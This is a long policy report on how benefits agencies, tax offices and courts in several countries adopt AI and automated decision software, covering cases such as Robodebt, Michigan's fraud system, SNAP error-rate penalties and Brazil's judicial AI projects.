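But courts rarely pay for their mistakes. Judges in the United States and Britain are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings, so they risk only reversal and embarrassment. Judges are also not allowed to delegate their decisions. It's hard to tell how much of their caution comes from that restriction and how much from fear of reversal, because both would slow adoption in the same way.

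Benefits agencies are the more useful test. Those in the US and Australia automated even though they faced heavy legal exposure in principle. US claimants have had a constitutional right to a hearing before an agency cuts off their welfare since *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. Australians could challenge a Robodebt bill at a tribunal for free.

One explanation is that the errors fell on people who rarely sue. If an agency sends out 100,000 false debts of A$2,000 and 2% of people appeal and win, it loses A$4 million in the first year, while the remaining A$196 million still appears in its accounts as money to be recovered. The other 98% may not know that the debt is wrong, or may pay because a lawyer would cost more. A class action may eventually make the government return everything, but by then the managers who approved the scheme may have left, and the treasury pays the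 refunds.

An agency can keep a disputed practice going if it can cancel the debt of anyone who reaches court, and parts of the Robodebt record fit this closely. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging from 2017, but their first-level decisions were unpublished and set no binding precedent. The department didn't appeal, since an appeal could have produced a public ruling, and it went on averaging other people's income. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. A second woman, Deanna Amato, sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

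Michigan's design had a similar effect. A claimant who never saw the questionnaire couldn't object, and some people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund. Decisions that are harder to notice produce fewer appeals, so an agency that judges its software by the number of appeals will conclude that it works well.

The Dutch case fits less well. Parents did go to court, but many lost because the country's highest administrative court accepted the law's harsh all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Lawsuits couldn't deter the tax authority while it was winning them.

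These three cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for going badly wrong. The Swedish agencies whose software made 121 million decisions in a year didn't face a bill anything like Robodebt's, and most of those decisions probably paid people what they were due, which gave them no reason to sue. The claimants' silence therefore better explains why bad automation lasted for years than why benefits agencies automated in the first place. Regular data, formula-based rules and statutes such as Britain's already gave the agencies enough reason to automate.

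Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite knowing it was unlawful, according to The Independent's report on the inquiry, so a lack of legal advice wasn't the problem either. Legal exposure would have stopped them only if they had faced the consequences quickly and personally.

Agencies that responded sensibly to the fear of appeals would automate approvals and keep people on refusals and accusations, because approved claimants have nothing to challenge. Germany's tax law partly does this by sending doubtful returns to officials. Michigan instead automated accusations, the decisions most likely to ruin somebody and to be wrong. The program collected penalties, so each false finding counted as income until someone successfully disputed it.

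### What agencies changed afterward

The financial regulator APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that Australia stopped relying on averaging alone and that its prime minister apologized in June 2020. According to Services Australia, in November 2023 the government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations by its own count. The Commission's list has 57 because it also includes a call to open more Cabinet papers to the public, which the government rejected.

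One recommendation was a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would explain the decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the software's rules. The government began consulting on the framework in late 2024. A narrower duty takes effect sooner. From December 10, 2026, Australian agencies must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their software makes, or substantially helps to make, using personal information. A person billed by a scheme like Robodebt could then learn that software was involved, but not necessarily that it had divided her income by 26.

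The Dutch tax authority stopped using its risk model in 2020. Parliament remedied the all-or-nothing rule by giving officials discretion to reduce repayments in cases of hardship, and the government set up a public register of algorithms. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act may help agencies detect discrimination in their systems by allowing them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data for that purpose. An agency that isn't allowed to know people's ethnicity has trouble finding out whether its fraud model keeps selecting one group.

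Michigan lawmakers cut the penalties and barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had spotted a discrepancy. An employee now has to examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. The rule matters more because federal requirements for high-impact AI don't apply to state agencies. Under it, MiDAS's successors can recommend a fraud finding but can't make one alone. The rule doesn't specify how long the employee spends on each case or how many she has to finish in a day.

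## How do budgets, purchasing, staffing and caseloads affect adoption?

Michigan's rule that an employee must examine every suspected fraud works only if the state can pay enough employees. Money and staff also affect whether an agency can get AI at all. To some extent, rich, well-staffed agencies adopt it first. But an agency that can't hire has more reason to want software, so a staff shortage can also speed up adoption.

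### How a US agency buys AI

A federal agency starts work on its budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings. A benefits office that wanted software to read photographed payslips in fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, would have to start planning the request around April 2027. At that point, its managers could only guess what such software would do and cost by the time they could buy it.

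The software also has to pass security checks. If it runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor usually needs approval through FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. The agency then does its own security assessment before granting the system an authorization to operate. Both procedures suit software that rarely changes, because a major change usually requires another assessment, but an AI company may replace its model several times a year.

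The office signs the contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose purchasing rules make it slow to try a product, change it and try again. Improving the software once it is in use also takes time. To survey claimants about misread payslips, for example, the office may need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months.

The Technology Modernization Fund lets agencies get money outside the regular budget cycle. It has funded more than 60 projects at 34 agencies and put $51 million into AI-related work. But agencies must submit detailed plans covering several years and generally have to repay the money from savings or future budgets, which is a large commitment for an experiment.

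Government-wide purchasing deals simplify contracting for agencies. Under its OneGov strategy, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, negotiates software prices once for every agency. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to charge agencies $1 for a year of their chatbots. GSA also supports USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try AI models. Small agencies should gain most, because negotiating a contract takes about as much work for an agency with 300 employees as for one with 300,000.

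A $1 chatbot can draft a letter, but it can't open the benefits office's claim files. Giving it access requires security checks and paid engineering work. Agencies that rely on the same few suppliers also share the same risks. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a political dispute, so an agency can lose a model for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

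### Large agencies, contractors and cities

Larger federal agencies report far more AI use cases, and the gap is growing.

| Agency size | Employees | Average use cases, 2024 | Average use cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than 15,000 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize | 1,000 to 14,999 | 32 | 48 |
| Small | Under 1,000 | 4 | 5 |

Part of this gap is unsurprising because large agencies have more offices and tasks. An agency with 500 employees and five use cases has one for every 100 people, while an agency with 60,000 employees and 211 use cases has one for every 284. Small agencies may therefore not be behind relative to their size. Size also doesn't explain why Social Security, which has about 50,000 employees, has fewer AI use cases than the average midsize agency.

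Most agencies depend on contractors to get AI into daily use. Agencies build about half of the projects still in development themselves, but contractors are involved in 72% of fully deployed systems. Agencies may have recently become better at building their own AI, so newer projects are more often built in-house. Or they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to turn it into something thousands of employees can use. The second explanation seems likelier, because the government has posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise since the start of 2025. The figures on who builds these systems are incomplete, because agencies didn't report who developed most of their use cases.

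Cities depend on vendors even more. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities couldn't develop their own AI. They buy it under the same rules they use for pencils and school buses, and some of those rules are decades old.

Those rules usually require more scrutiny as the price rises, so city staff can acquire a free or very cheap AI tool without the usual purchasing checks. But price is a poor guide to risk. A free chatbot that a social worker uses to summarize a child-protection file could do more harm than a $200,000 payroll system. Seven cities, most of them fairly large, can't represent thousands of local governments, but the researchers also found these price thresholds in the cities' own purchasing handbooks.

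Purchasing rules delay expensive systems much more than cheap tools. This probably helps explain why chatbots spread quickly through offices whose main case-processing software is decades old.

### Fewer staff and more AI plans at the IRS

For a while the IRS had plenty of money for AI. A 2022 law gave the agency $79.4 billion to spend through 2031, but later laws took back or blocked about two-thirds of it. In 2025 the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff. Money (2026) puts the loss among auditors at nearly a third.

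The cuts removed many of the people who worked on the agency's AI. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full or part time, according to GAO. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The chief technology officer's team had supported 11 AI projects, but it paused or stopped supporting 10 of them after half of the team left and two staffing contracts ended.

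The IRS also lost over 40% of its purchasing office, although about 80% of its AI use cases involve contracting. The Treasury, its parent department, began requiring secretary-level approval for every new contract. Every six months, staff had to justify the license for a platform that supports several AI projects. The IRS canceled a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it.

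Yet the IRS plans to use more AI. In August 2025 the Treasury's chief information officer told all its technology offices to start building approved AI into their work immediately. The research unit spent about $28 million on AI in fiscal 2025 and expected to spend $32 million the next year. Some projects respond to staff shortages. For example, one of the agency's main tax systems uses a 60-year-old programming language, and AI that explains and rewrites the code would let the IRS manage with fewer specialists in that language.

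Agencies don't always adopt the AI they plan to use, and staff cuts favor AI that finishes a task over AI that finds work for people. A voice bot can answer a call that no employee is free to take, but a model that ranks tax returns for audit needs auditors. One IRS official said the agency might not deploy such a model because nobody would be available to do the audits. The IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal 2025, down from 335,000 the year before. Fewer audits also mean fewer results for training the next model.

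Pressure has made the IRS more eager to use AI, but GAO found that the agency hadn't identified the skills it needed to support the technology. A hiring freeze also prevents it from replacing the data scientists who left.

### The new penalty for food-aid errors

States face stronger pressure because a federal law will charge them for payment errors. They run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food, and until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states will pay a share starting in October 2027, based on their payment error rates.

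The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits paid. It was 10.62% nationally in fiscal 2025, mostly because of overpayments. Most errors are honest mistakes, often by officials, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the new charge.

Michigan had an error rate of 9.89%, which would cost it about $300 million a year. That implies it pays out roughly $3 billion in benefits.

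| Error rate | State's share of benefits | Approximate yearly cost to Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $150 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $300 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $450 million |

Because the charge rises in steps, a tiny increase in a state's rate can be very expensive. If Michigan's rate had been 0.11 percentage points higher, the state would owe another $150 million. The law also delays the charge for states with rates of 13.33% or more, which rewards some of the worst performers. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% and will probably owe about $100 million as a result.

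Several states have bought AI to find errors. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, uses AI and written rules to check a case before the state pays. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state introduced it while trying to comply with the new law. The tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found $150,000 in possible errors, or less than $9 a case, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $75 million in errors Michigan makes every three months. This may understate the tool's value, because an error caught at the start would otherwise have continued for months.

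Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that scores cases by risk, and SAS says the software helped find $130,000 in monthly overpayments. That is about 0.16% of the benefits Nevada pays each month. But the state's error rate was 6.22%, and lowering it by a little more than 0.2 points would bring it under a threshold and save about $50 million a year. Even a mediocre tool could therefore be an excellent investment for a state so close to the threshold.

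West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and faces a possible charge of about $30 million. Florida lawmakers approved $4 million for machine learning, and the state faces a possible charge of about $900 million. West Virginia expects its system to be fully working by early 2027. The first charges depend on error rates in fiscal 2025 and 2026, which have both ended, so a system that starts work in 2027 can't lower a state's charge before fiscal 2030.

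A state can also lower its payment error rate without making better decisions, because refusing an eligible family doesn't count as a payment error. Suppose 100 families are each entitled to $300 a month, and the office overpays 30 of them by $100 each because their wages are irregular. If the office then demands more payslips from those 30, and half of them give up or are refused, the error rate falls even though 15 eligible families get nothing.

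| | Before | After stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| Families receiving benefits | 100 | 85 |
| Benefits paid | $33,000 | $27,000 |
| Overpayments | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Error rate | 9.1% | 5.6% |
| State's share of the cost | $3,300 | $0 |
| Eligible families who get nothing | 0 | 15 |

The office calculates benefits no more accurately than before, but the state no longer pays anything. Software that flags irregular wages would make this easier, even if it flagged them accurately and its designers never intended anyone to lose benefits. The ACLU of Michigan has raised this concern about incentives to deny benefits wrongly, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

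Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say caseworkers still make the decisions. Nevada says its system hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays. Michigan hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, the figure needed to judge whether those flags waste caseworkers' time or trouble families for no reason.

States could hire more caseworkers instead, but new ones often need a year or more to learn the rules. Since October 2026 the federal government has paid only 25% of states' SNAP administrative costs, down from 50%, according to CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. The state's share of a caseworker's $80,000 annual cost has therefore risen from $40,000 to $60,000. Michigan has budgeted $37.5 million to lower its SNAP payment error rate and has spent on more than software, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's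 *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*.

These states seem to have adopted AI because they faced a large cost and a vendor could sell them something for about $1 million, not because they had unusual technical skill or spare money. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who likewise said the law had helped push state governments into using AI.

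### Why nobody can order federal judges to use AI

White House instructions to adopt AI don't apply to federal courts, and the president must pass their budget request on to Congress unchanged. Judges are also independent of each other, so a chief judge can't make a colleague read AI summaries, whereas an IRS manager can change the software on thousands of examiners' screens over a weekend. This helps explain why federal courts have adopted AI one judge at a time.

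The courts' central administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 but didn't publish it. According to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026), the guidance covers the use, purchase and security of AI tools and warns judges not to delegate their core functions. Ho and Martin argue that judges now have poor options: avoid the most advanced AI, use a personal account on consumer terms, or rely on whatever comes with legal research products such as Westlaw.

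The third option is convenient because courts already pay for those products, but it may give judges weaker AI. When Ho's research group asked for a list of all federal crimes, Westlaw's AI tool found fewer than half as many as Google's Gemini Deep Research. Westlaw's tool also invented 121 legal provisions. Ho and Martin want the courts to run a secure system where judges can compare leading models. Stanford University, where Ho teaches, runs such a system for nearly 40,000 people. One or two engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors staff it, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

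That is a small sum for a judiciary that spends billions of dollars a year, so money alone can't explain why courts lack such a system. Ho and Martin mention staff shortages and trouble with basic tasks such as managing documents. South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to develop its own sentencing model, which Ho and Martin consider beyond the technical capacity of US courts. Some state courts can pool their efforts through the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that offers court staff a shared place to experiment, described on its page NCSC's *AI sandbox*.

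The federal judiciary is also slow to write rules about AI. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when someone offers AI output as evidence without an expert to explain it. For example, a police officer might testify that facial recognition software matched the defendant to a photograph, without knowing how the software works. The prosecutor would then have to show that the match meets the reliability standard for expert testimony.

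Many commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether such evidence should always need an expert. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend action, redrafted the rule so that the evidence would ordinarily need an expert, and planned further study. The rule is now more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly toward shelving the project.

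Rule 707 covers evidence, not judges' own use of AI, so the delay doesn't stop judges from using chatbots. It does show how long the judiciary takes to agree on rules about AI. Meanwhile, each court decides for itself how to handle AI. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no special orders on AI but will punish lawyers who cite fake cases, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

State courts seem more willing to buy AI for judges. Learned Hand sells an AI system that checks lawyers' claims and drafts memos and orders. LawNext (2026), citing a podcast interview with the company's founder, reports that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use it, and that the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the country's largest trial court, is exploring it. These figures don't show how many judges rely on the drafts.

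### AI-written claims and the German social courts

The strongest pressure on courts may come from the people who sue. Someone refused a benefit can now ask a chatbot to write an appeal in a few minutes, when they might once have given up. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls this "agentic flooding", which it defines as a rise in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains a public service.

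The study used language models to search for examples in 12 countries, and a person checked each one. Of 2,288 candidate services, it kept 84 where demand had changed, AI offered a plausible reason, and an official or reputable outside source had blamed AI. The largest group, with 19 cases, concerned courts and legal services, while nine cases concerned benefits. In 87% of the cases, people had used AI to write text and then handled the rest of the process themselves.

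Some of the clearest cases are in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits. Caseloads in some of these courts rose 55% in 2025, which the courts largely attribute to AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most claimants pay no court fee, so the effort of writing a claim used to be one of the main limits on how many were filed. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants have become more likely to win.

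A 55% rise in cases is hard for a court to absorb. If a court that used to receive and decide 1,000 cases a year now receives 1,550, and its judges work at the same speed, its backlog grows by 550 cases a year. To keep up, the judges would have to spend about 35% less time on each case, including those with 4,000 pages.

The study can't show how much of any rise AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and changes in the law or the economy can also send more people to court. The study included a case only if somebody had publicly blamed AI, which could exaggerate AI's role in the cases it found and miss others that nobody had investigated. Courts may also be overrepresented, because officials can recognize a chatbot's prose more easily than a form filled in by AI.

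Governments had responded in over half of the 84 cases. In 21 they introduced AI tools, and in 14 they made it harder to submit requests. Australia, for instance, has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 13 cases they made small changes to the service, such as a South Korean system for checking whether case numbers are genuine. Almost all of the AI tools handled a single step and made no decisions.

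Courts have fewer ways to limit demand than most public bodies. A busy court can't turn people away, and charging poor claimants to challenge a refused benefit would defeat much of the purpose of a social court. Hiring judges takes money that courts don't control. That leaves longer waits, help from software, or changes in the law, such as moving simple disputes out of court, as the Dutch did with speeding fines.

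Rising caseloads will therefore probably push courts toward AI that sorts, summarizes and drafts, even where judges can't let it decide. There is little sign so far that caseloads are pushing courts to let AI make judgments. But a judge with 550 extra cases and a 4,000-page submission will probably read the AI's summary first, and may read little else on a busy day.

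## What do fast courts and slow benefits agencies show?

Brazil's judges have far more cases than they can read closely, and their courts have adopted AI more widely than US federal courts have. Amsterdam spent years building a fraud model for welfare applications and then dropped it. These exceptions help explain adoption because a typical tax office has tidy data, fixed rules, legal permission and money, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered.

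### Brazil's courts

In 2025, 94% of judicial bodies in Brazil had used AI in the previous 12 months, compared with 55% of federal and state executive bodies, according to *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial*, a table from Cetic.br, a research center that tracks Brazil's use of digital technology. Courts tend to be large, but size explains only part of the gap, because only 67% of all public bodies with at least 250 staff used AI. The share among city governments was 27%, according to *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026).

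The survey counts whole organizations, as the OECD's tax survey does, so their figures can be compared. Brazil's courts, at 94%, are ahead of the world's tax administrations, at 69%, although the tax figure is two years older.

In late 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises most of the country's courts, listed 157 AI projects in 43 courts, 92 of them in regular use (*Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, 2025). The most common tasks were summarizing texts (69 projects), classifying documents or cases (59) and writing text such as draft orders and judgments (56). Courts could name several tasks for each project. At the Superior Court of Justice, a system called Logos produces case reports and draft decisions, according to Bonin's *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*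 (2026).

Software has more influence when it drafts a judgment than when it drafts a letter, because a judgment must include a decision on who wins. Software that writes up an outcome the judge has chosen is only drafting, but software that also proposes the outcome is making a recommendation, even if the court calls it a drafting tool.

Caseload is the obvious motive for courts to adopt AI. Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Court and the CNJ, cited 75 million cases when he defended the courts' use of AI in June 2026 (Brasil 247, *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário*, 2026). Roberto Corcioli, a judge in São Paulo, moved to a civil court in 2025 only because he was willing to use AI on its huge, repetitive workload. He told Galf that this was "not a blind delegation" and that his team checks everything (*Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para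 controle*, 2026).

Brazil also has a national platform of case data, called CODEX, but electronic case files probably helped more. Only 29 of the 157 projects use CODEX, and courts named data quality as an obstacle as often as any other (60 projects), so Brazil is not a clear example of the data explanation. By comparison, 58 projects connect to PJe, the most widely used electronic filing system, and a language model can summarize a file in PJe without any national database.

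The boom in projects may be partly due to how they were counted. By the council's figures, 128 of the 157 projects began in 2024 or 2025, which leaves only 29 older ones. Yet its survey for 2023 counted 140 projects in 62 judicial bodies. Either the courts abandoned most of their early projects or the later survey missed them. It is plausible that the survey missed them, since the council collected the answers in 13 days, according to CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025).

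### Brazil's 2025 rules

The council's *Resolução nº 615* (2025) is more permissive than the policy in England and Wales, where judges may use only approved tools. Brazilian judges should preferably use a system their court provides, but they may subscribe to a commercial language model if the court offers no system tailored to judicial use. They must take training, and they may not give an outside model sealed documents unless the data are anonymized or otherwise protected. The model may support a decision but not make one on its own, and the judge remains fully responsible.

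The resolution bans courts from using software that allows no human review of its results. It also bans software that uses a person's traits or behavior to predict whether they will commit crimes, if the prediction forms part of the reasoning for a decision. The Wisconsin bail tool, which scores defendants partly on their criminal history, would probably be illegal in a Brazilian court. Brazil seems to have many more AI projects in its courts than the United States, but it has stricter limits on one of the uses that American courts adopted first.

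CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615* (2025) lists identifying patterns in people's behavior and weighing evidence among high-risk uses. Courts rated only six of the 157 projects high-risk and had not yet assessed 40. High-risk systems need an impact assessment, but courts reported having one for only two projects.

A judge doesn't have to tell the parties that AI helped write a ruling, although the court's internal system must log it. AI can help with almost every stage of preparing a decision, from the first analysis of the case to the final revision, according to a manual for judges in Rio de Janeiro described by Queiroz (2026) in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. In *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* (2026), Barboza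 and Buss argue that the council's rules still don't cover decisive stages of judging. A summary written by software, for example, can determine what the judge sees.

### China, Argentina and India

China's Supreme People's Court has promoted "smart courts" since the mid-2010s. Courts across the country use software to transcribe hearings, find similar cases and draft documents. In some courts, software compares a judge's draft with past judgments in similar cases and warns the judge if the outcome looks unusual. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court ruled out letting AI replace judges and said its output could serve only as a reference.

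Formally, then, AI has about the same authority in Chinese courts as in Brazilian ones. In practice it may have more, because in some Chinese courts the warning also goes to the judge's superiors, and a judge who ignores it may have to justify herself. A Brazilian judge can delete a bad draft without explanation. Contrary to the usual account of discretion, Chinese judges' wide discretion gave court leaders a reason to adopt AI, because the leaders regard inconsistent judgments as a problem.

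Prometea, Argentina's best-known AI system, began in 2017 in the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires, though it is often described as a court system. Prosecutors there write opinions for the city's highest court. Prometea finds earlier rulings on the same issue, asks the user a few questions and drafts the opinion, which a prosecutor reviews and signs. Its developers reported that 1,000 opinions in housing cases took 45 days with the system and 174 without it. These are the developers' own figures, and they come from the kind of repetitive case that suits software best. Prometea is good evidence that a legal office can automate a narrow task early, but it provides little evidence about courts.

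India's courts have had less success. They have more than 50 million pending cases and a national database of case records, the National Judicial Data Grid. In 2021 the Supreme Court unveiled an AI research tool for judges, but in 2025 the government said it was still experimental and needed specialized processors before anyone could deploy it. In July 2026 two newer tools, one for legal research and one that helps judges dictate orders, were also still in pilots, according to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees (roughly $6 million) for AI and other new technology in the courts.

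Brazil's judges have heavier caseloads than India's, but not by enough to explain why Brazil has 92 AI systems in regular use and India has pilots. Brazil has about 18,000 judges, with roughly 4,000 pending cases each, and India has about 21,000, with roughly 2,500 each. Another difference is that no single body in India issues AI rules for every court. The Supreme Court and the 25 high courts each decide how their courts may use AI.

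### Estonia's robot judge

In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry said that the country had no "robot judge" project and had never aimed to have one. It was denying a 2019 report in the magazine *Wired* that the ministry wanted such a system to decide small claims of up to €7,000. The report spread widely, and people still cite it as proof that a court has handed judging to AI.

Estonia has a highly digital court system. Parties file documents online, speech recognition helps transcribe hearings, and creditors can claim undisputed debts through an electronic procedure much like Germany's payment orders. None of these tasks requires software to weigh one side's evidence against the other's.

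Elsewhere in its government, Estonia does let software decide some unemployment insurance claims automatically, as the law allows. Estonia's government, one of the most digital in the world, therefore divides authority much as Germany's does, with software deciding routine benefits and undisputed debts, and judges deciding disputes.

### Software for disability hearings

The US Social Security Administration's hearing offices look like courts and handle difficult evidence, but they adopted AI before most courts. About 1,500 administrative law judges in 162 offices hear appeals from disability claimants who have already been denied twice. The judges decide whether a claimant's condition is severe, whether it matches one on an official list and, if not, what work the claimant can still do. Most people who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 died before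 they received a final decision.

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool called Insight that checks written decisions for about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, when a draft relies on a rule for older workers, Insight extracts the rule from the text, looks up the claimant's date of birth in the agency's records, and alerts the writer if the claimant is too young for it. Staff who review appeals have had the tool since late 2017, and those who prepare hearing decisions have had it since late 2018.

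Insight comments on a human's draft instead of supplying one, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the five authority levels. It has less authority than a system that recommends "refuse", because it doesn't propose an outcome or a correction. This may be a good way to use software where discretion is wide, because the judge decides first and the software then checks for mistakes. An alert can still change the result if it sends her back to evidence she had overlooked.

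The agency also used a model to predict which pending cases were likely to succeed, and staff generally worked on those first. The model flagged about 10% of cases, but only 2.5% to 3% of all cases won, so at least two-thirds of the flagged claimants were not going to win. Adjudicators never saw the predictions, so a wrong one changed how long people waited but shouldn't have biased the decision.

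Glaze and colleagues attribute the early adoption to several steps taken by the office that reviews appeals. The office had recorded its reasoning as structured data, using a decision tree that covered about 2,000 types of decision. It had clarified its rules, which made errors easier to define. It had also recruited lawyers trained in statistics or computer science, who knew what a defective decision looked like and how software might find one.

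When the office asked for extra staff, the agency refused, so the office's leaders raised productivity to free up existing staff. Staff closed an average of 94 cases each in fiscal 2009 and 161 in 2017. The office moved about 6% of its staff to long-term analysis and at first kept quiet about the work, an approach that Glaze and colleagues call "stealth innovation". The agency spent millions of dollars on Insight only after a prototype existed.

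The account comes partly from insiders. Gerald Ray, one of the four authors, had been a senior official in the appeals office, and Kurt Glaze built Insight while working there. They knew details an outsider would miss, but they also had a reason to emphasize good leadership. They acknowledge that formal evaluations of the tool's effect on accuracy have been limited. The agency's internal studies linked Insight to better and faster work, but this could also be because more careful staff used the tool more.

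The agency began expanding its use of AI in its disability programs around 2024, according to *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, a report announcement from the National Academy of Social Insurance.

Theories of discretion would have predicted a slow start here, as Glaze and colleagues note. But the agency had already narrowed its judges' discretion with a five-step test, standard templates and fixed rules on age and education. Criminal courts have no rules as detailed for deciding whether to believe a witness. Insight is therefore good evidence that AI can help with difficult judgments once an agency has divided them into steps, but weaker evidence that discretion doesn't matter.

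### Two benefits models that were withdrawn

Amsterdam took more care than most benefits offices when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant. The city left out gender, nationality and age, published information about the project, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

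When the city tested the first version, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The model didn't use nationality, but other facts about an applicant can be related to it. The developers corrected this by giving some past cases more weight in training. When they tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it that November.

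Sweden's social insurance agency was much less open about the fraud model it had used on sick-child claims since 2013. In 2024 the journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The agency wouldn't disclose how the model worked, so the journalists relied on data that a government inspectorate had collected earlier. The agency later stopped using the model while Sweden's data protection authority was looking into it.

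Both systems ranked people for investigation and did not decide claims, so stopping them barely reduced how much either agency automates. Sweden's social insurance agency still pays benefits with rules-based software.

The two withdrawals have different explanations. Amsterdam found the fault itself in a pilot that lasted a few months, whereas the Swedish model ran for over a decade before outsiders exposed it. The simplest explanation for Amsterdam's decision is that the software didn't work, which theories of adoption tend to leave out. The city's politicians also had strong reason to fear a biased fraud model after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

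### The cases compared

The ratings below are rough judgments, and each describes the task that the software performs. "Pressure" means the workload relative to staff.

| Case | Central data | Discretion | Legal permission | Resources | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's courts | Yes, but few projects use it | High | Support only | Own technical staff | Very high | Widespread, drafts and may recommend |
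| China's courts | Yes | High | Support only | Strong state backing | High | Widespread, recommends and warns |
| Buenos Aires prosecutors | Own files and past rulings | Low in the chosen cases | Prosecutor signs | Small expert team | Moderate | Early, drafts |
| India's courts | Yes, for case records | High | Each high court decides | Small budget, lack of processors | Very high | Mostly pilots |
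| Estonia's courts | Yes | Low for undisputed debts | Automated steps only | Strong digital services | Low | No robot judge, automated procedure |
| US disability hearings | Yes | High, within fixed steps | Support only | Redirected staff, later millions | Very high | Early, checks drafts |
| Amsterdam welfare | Yes, in the city | Moderate | Ranking allowed | Adequate | Moderate | Dropped after a pilot |
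| Swedish social insurance | Yes, nationally | Moderate for suspecting fraud | Ranking allowed | Strong | Moderate | Ranked for a decade, then withdrawn |

AI adoption most closely tracks the pressure agencies are under. Brazil, China and Social Security's hearing offices all had far too many cases and adopted AI widely, while Estonia was under little pressure and never tried to build an AI judge. The OECD usually advises governments to start with high-benefit, low-risk uses of AI. Using AI in courts isn't low-risk, and the OECD suspects that backlogs are one reason courts went ahead anyway. A financial penalty put similar pressure on US states, which bought error-finding software for food aid.

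India's experience shows that pressure isn't enough, so having staff who can build the software comes second. Brazilian courts developed 99 of their 157 projects without outside partners. According to Cetic.br, 96% of judicial bodies offered their IT staff training in AI, compared with 58% of executive bodies. Among the bodies that use AI, 72% of judicial ones developed it with other public bodies, compared with 51% of executive ones, according to Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais que possuem parcerias*.

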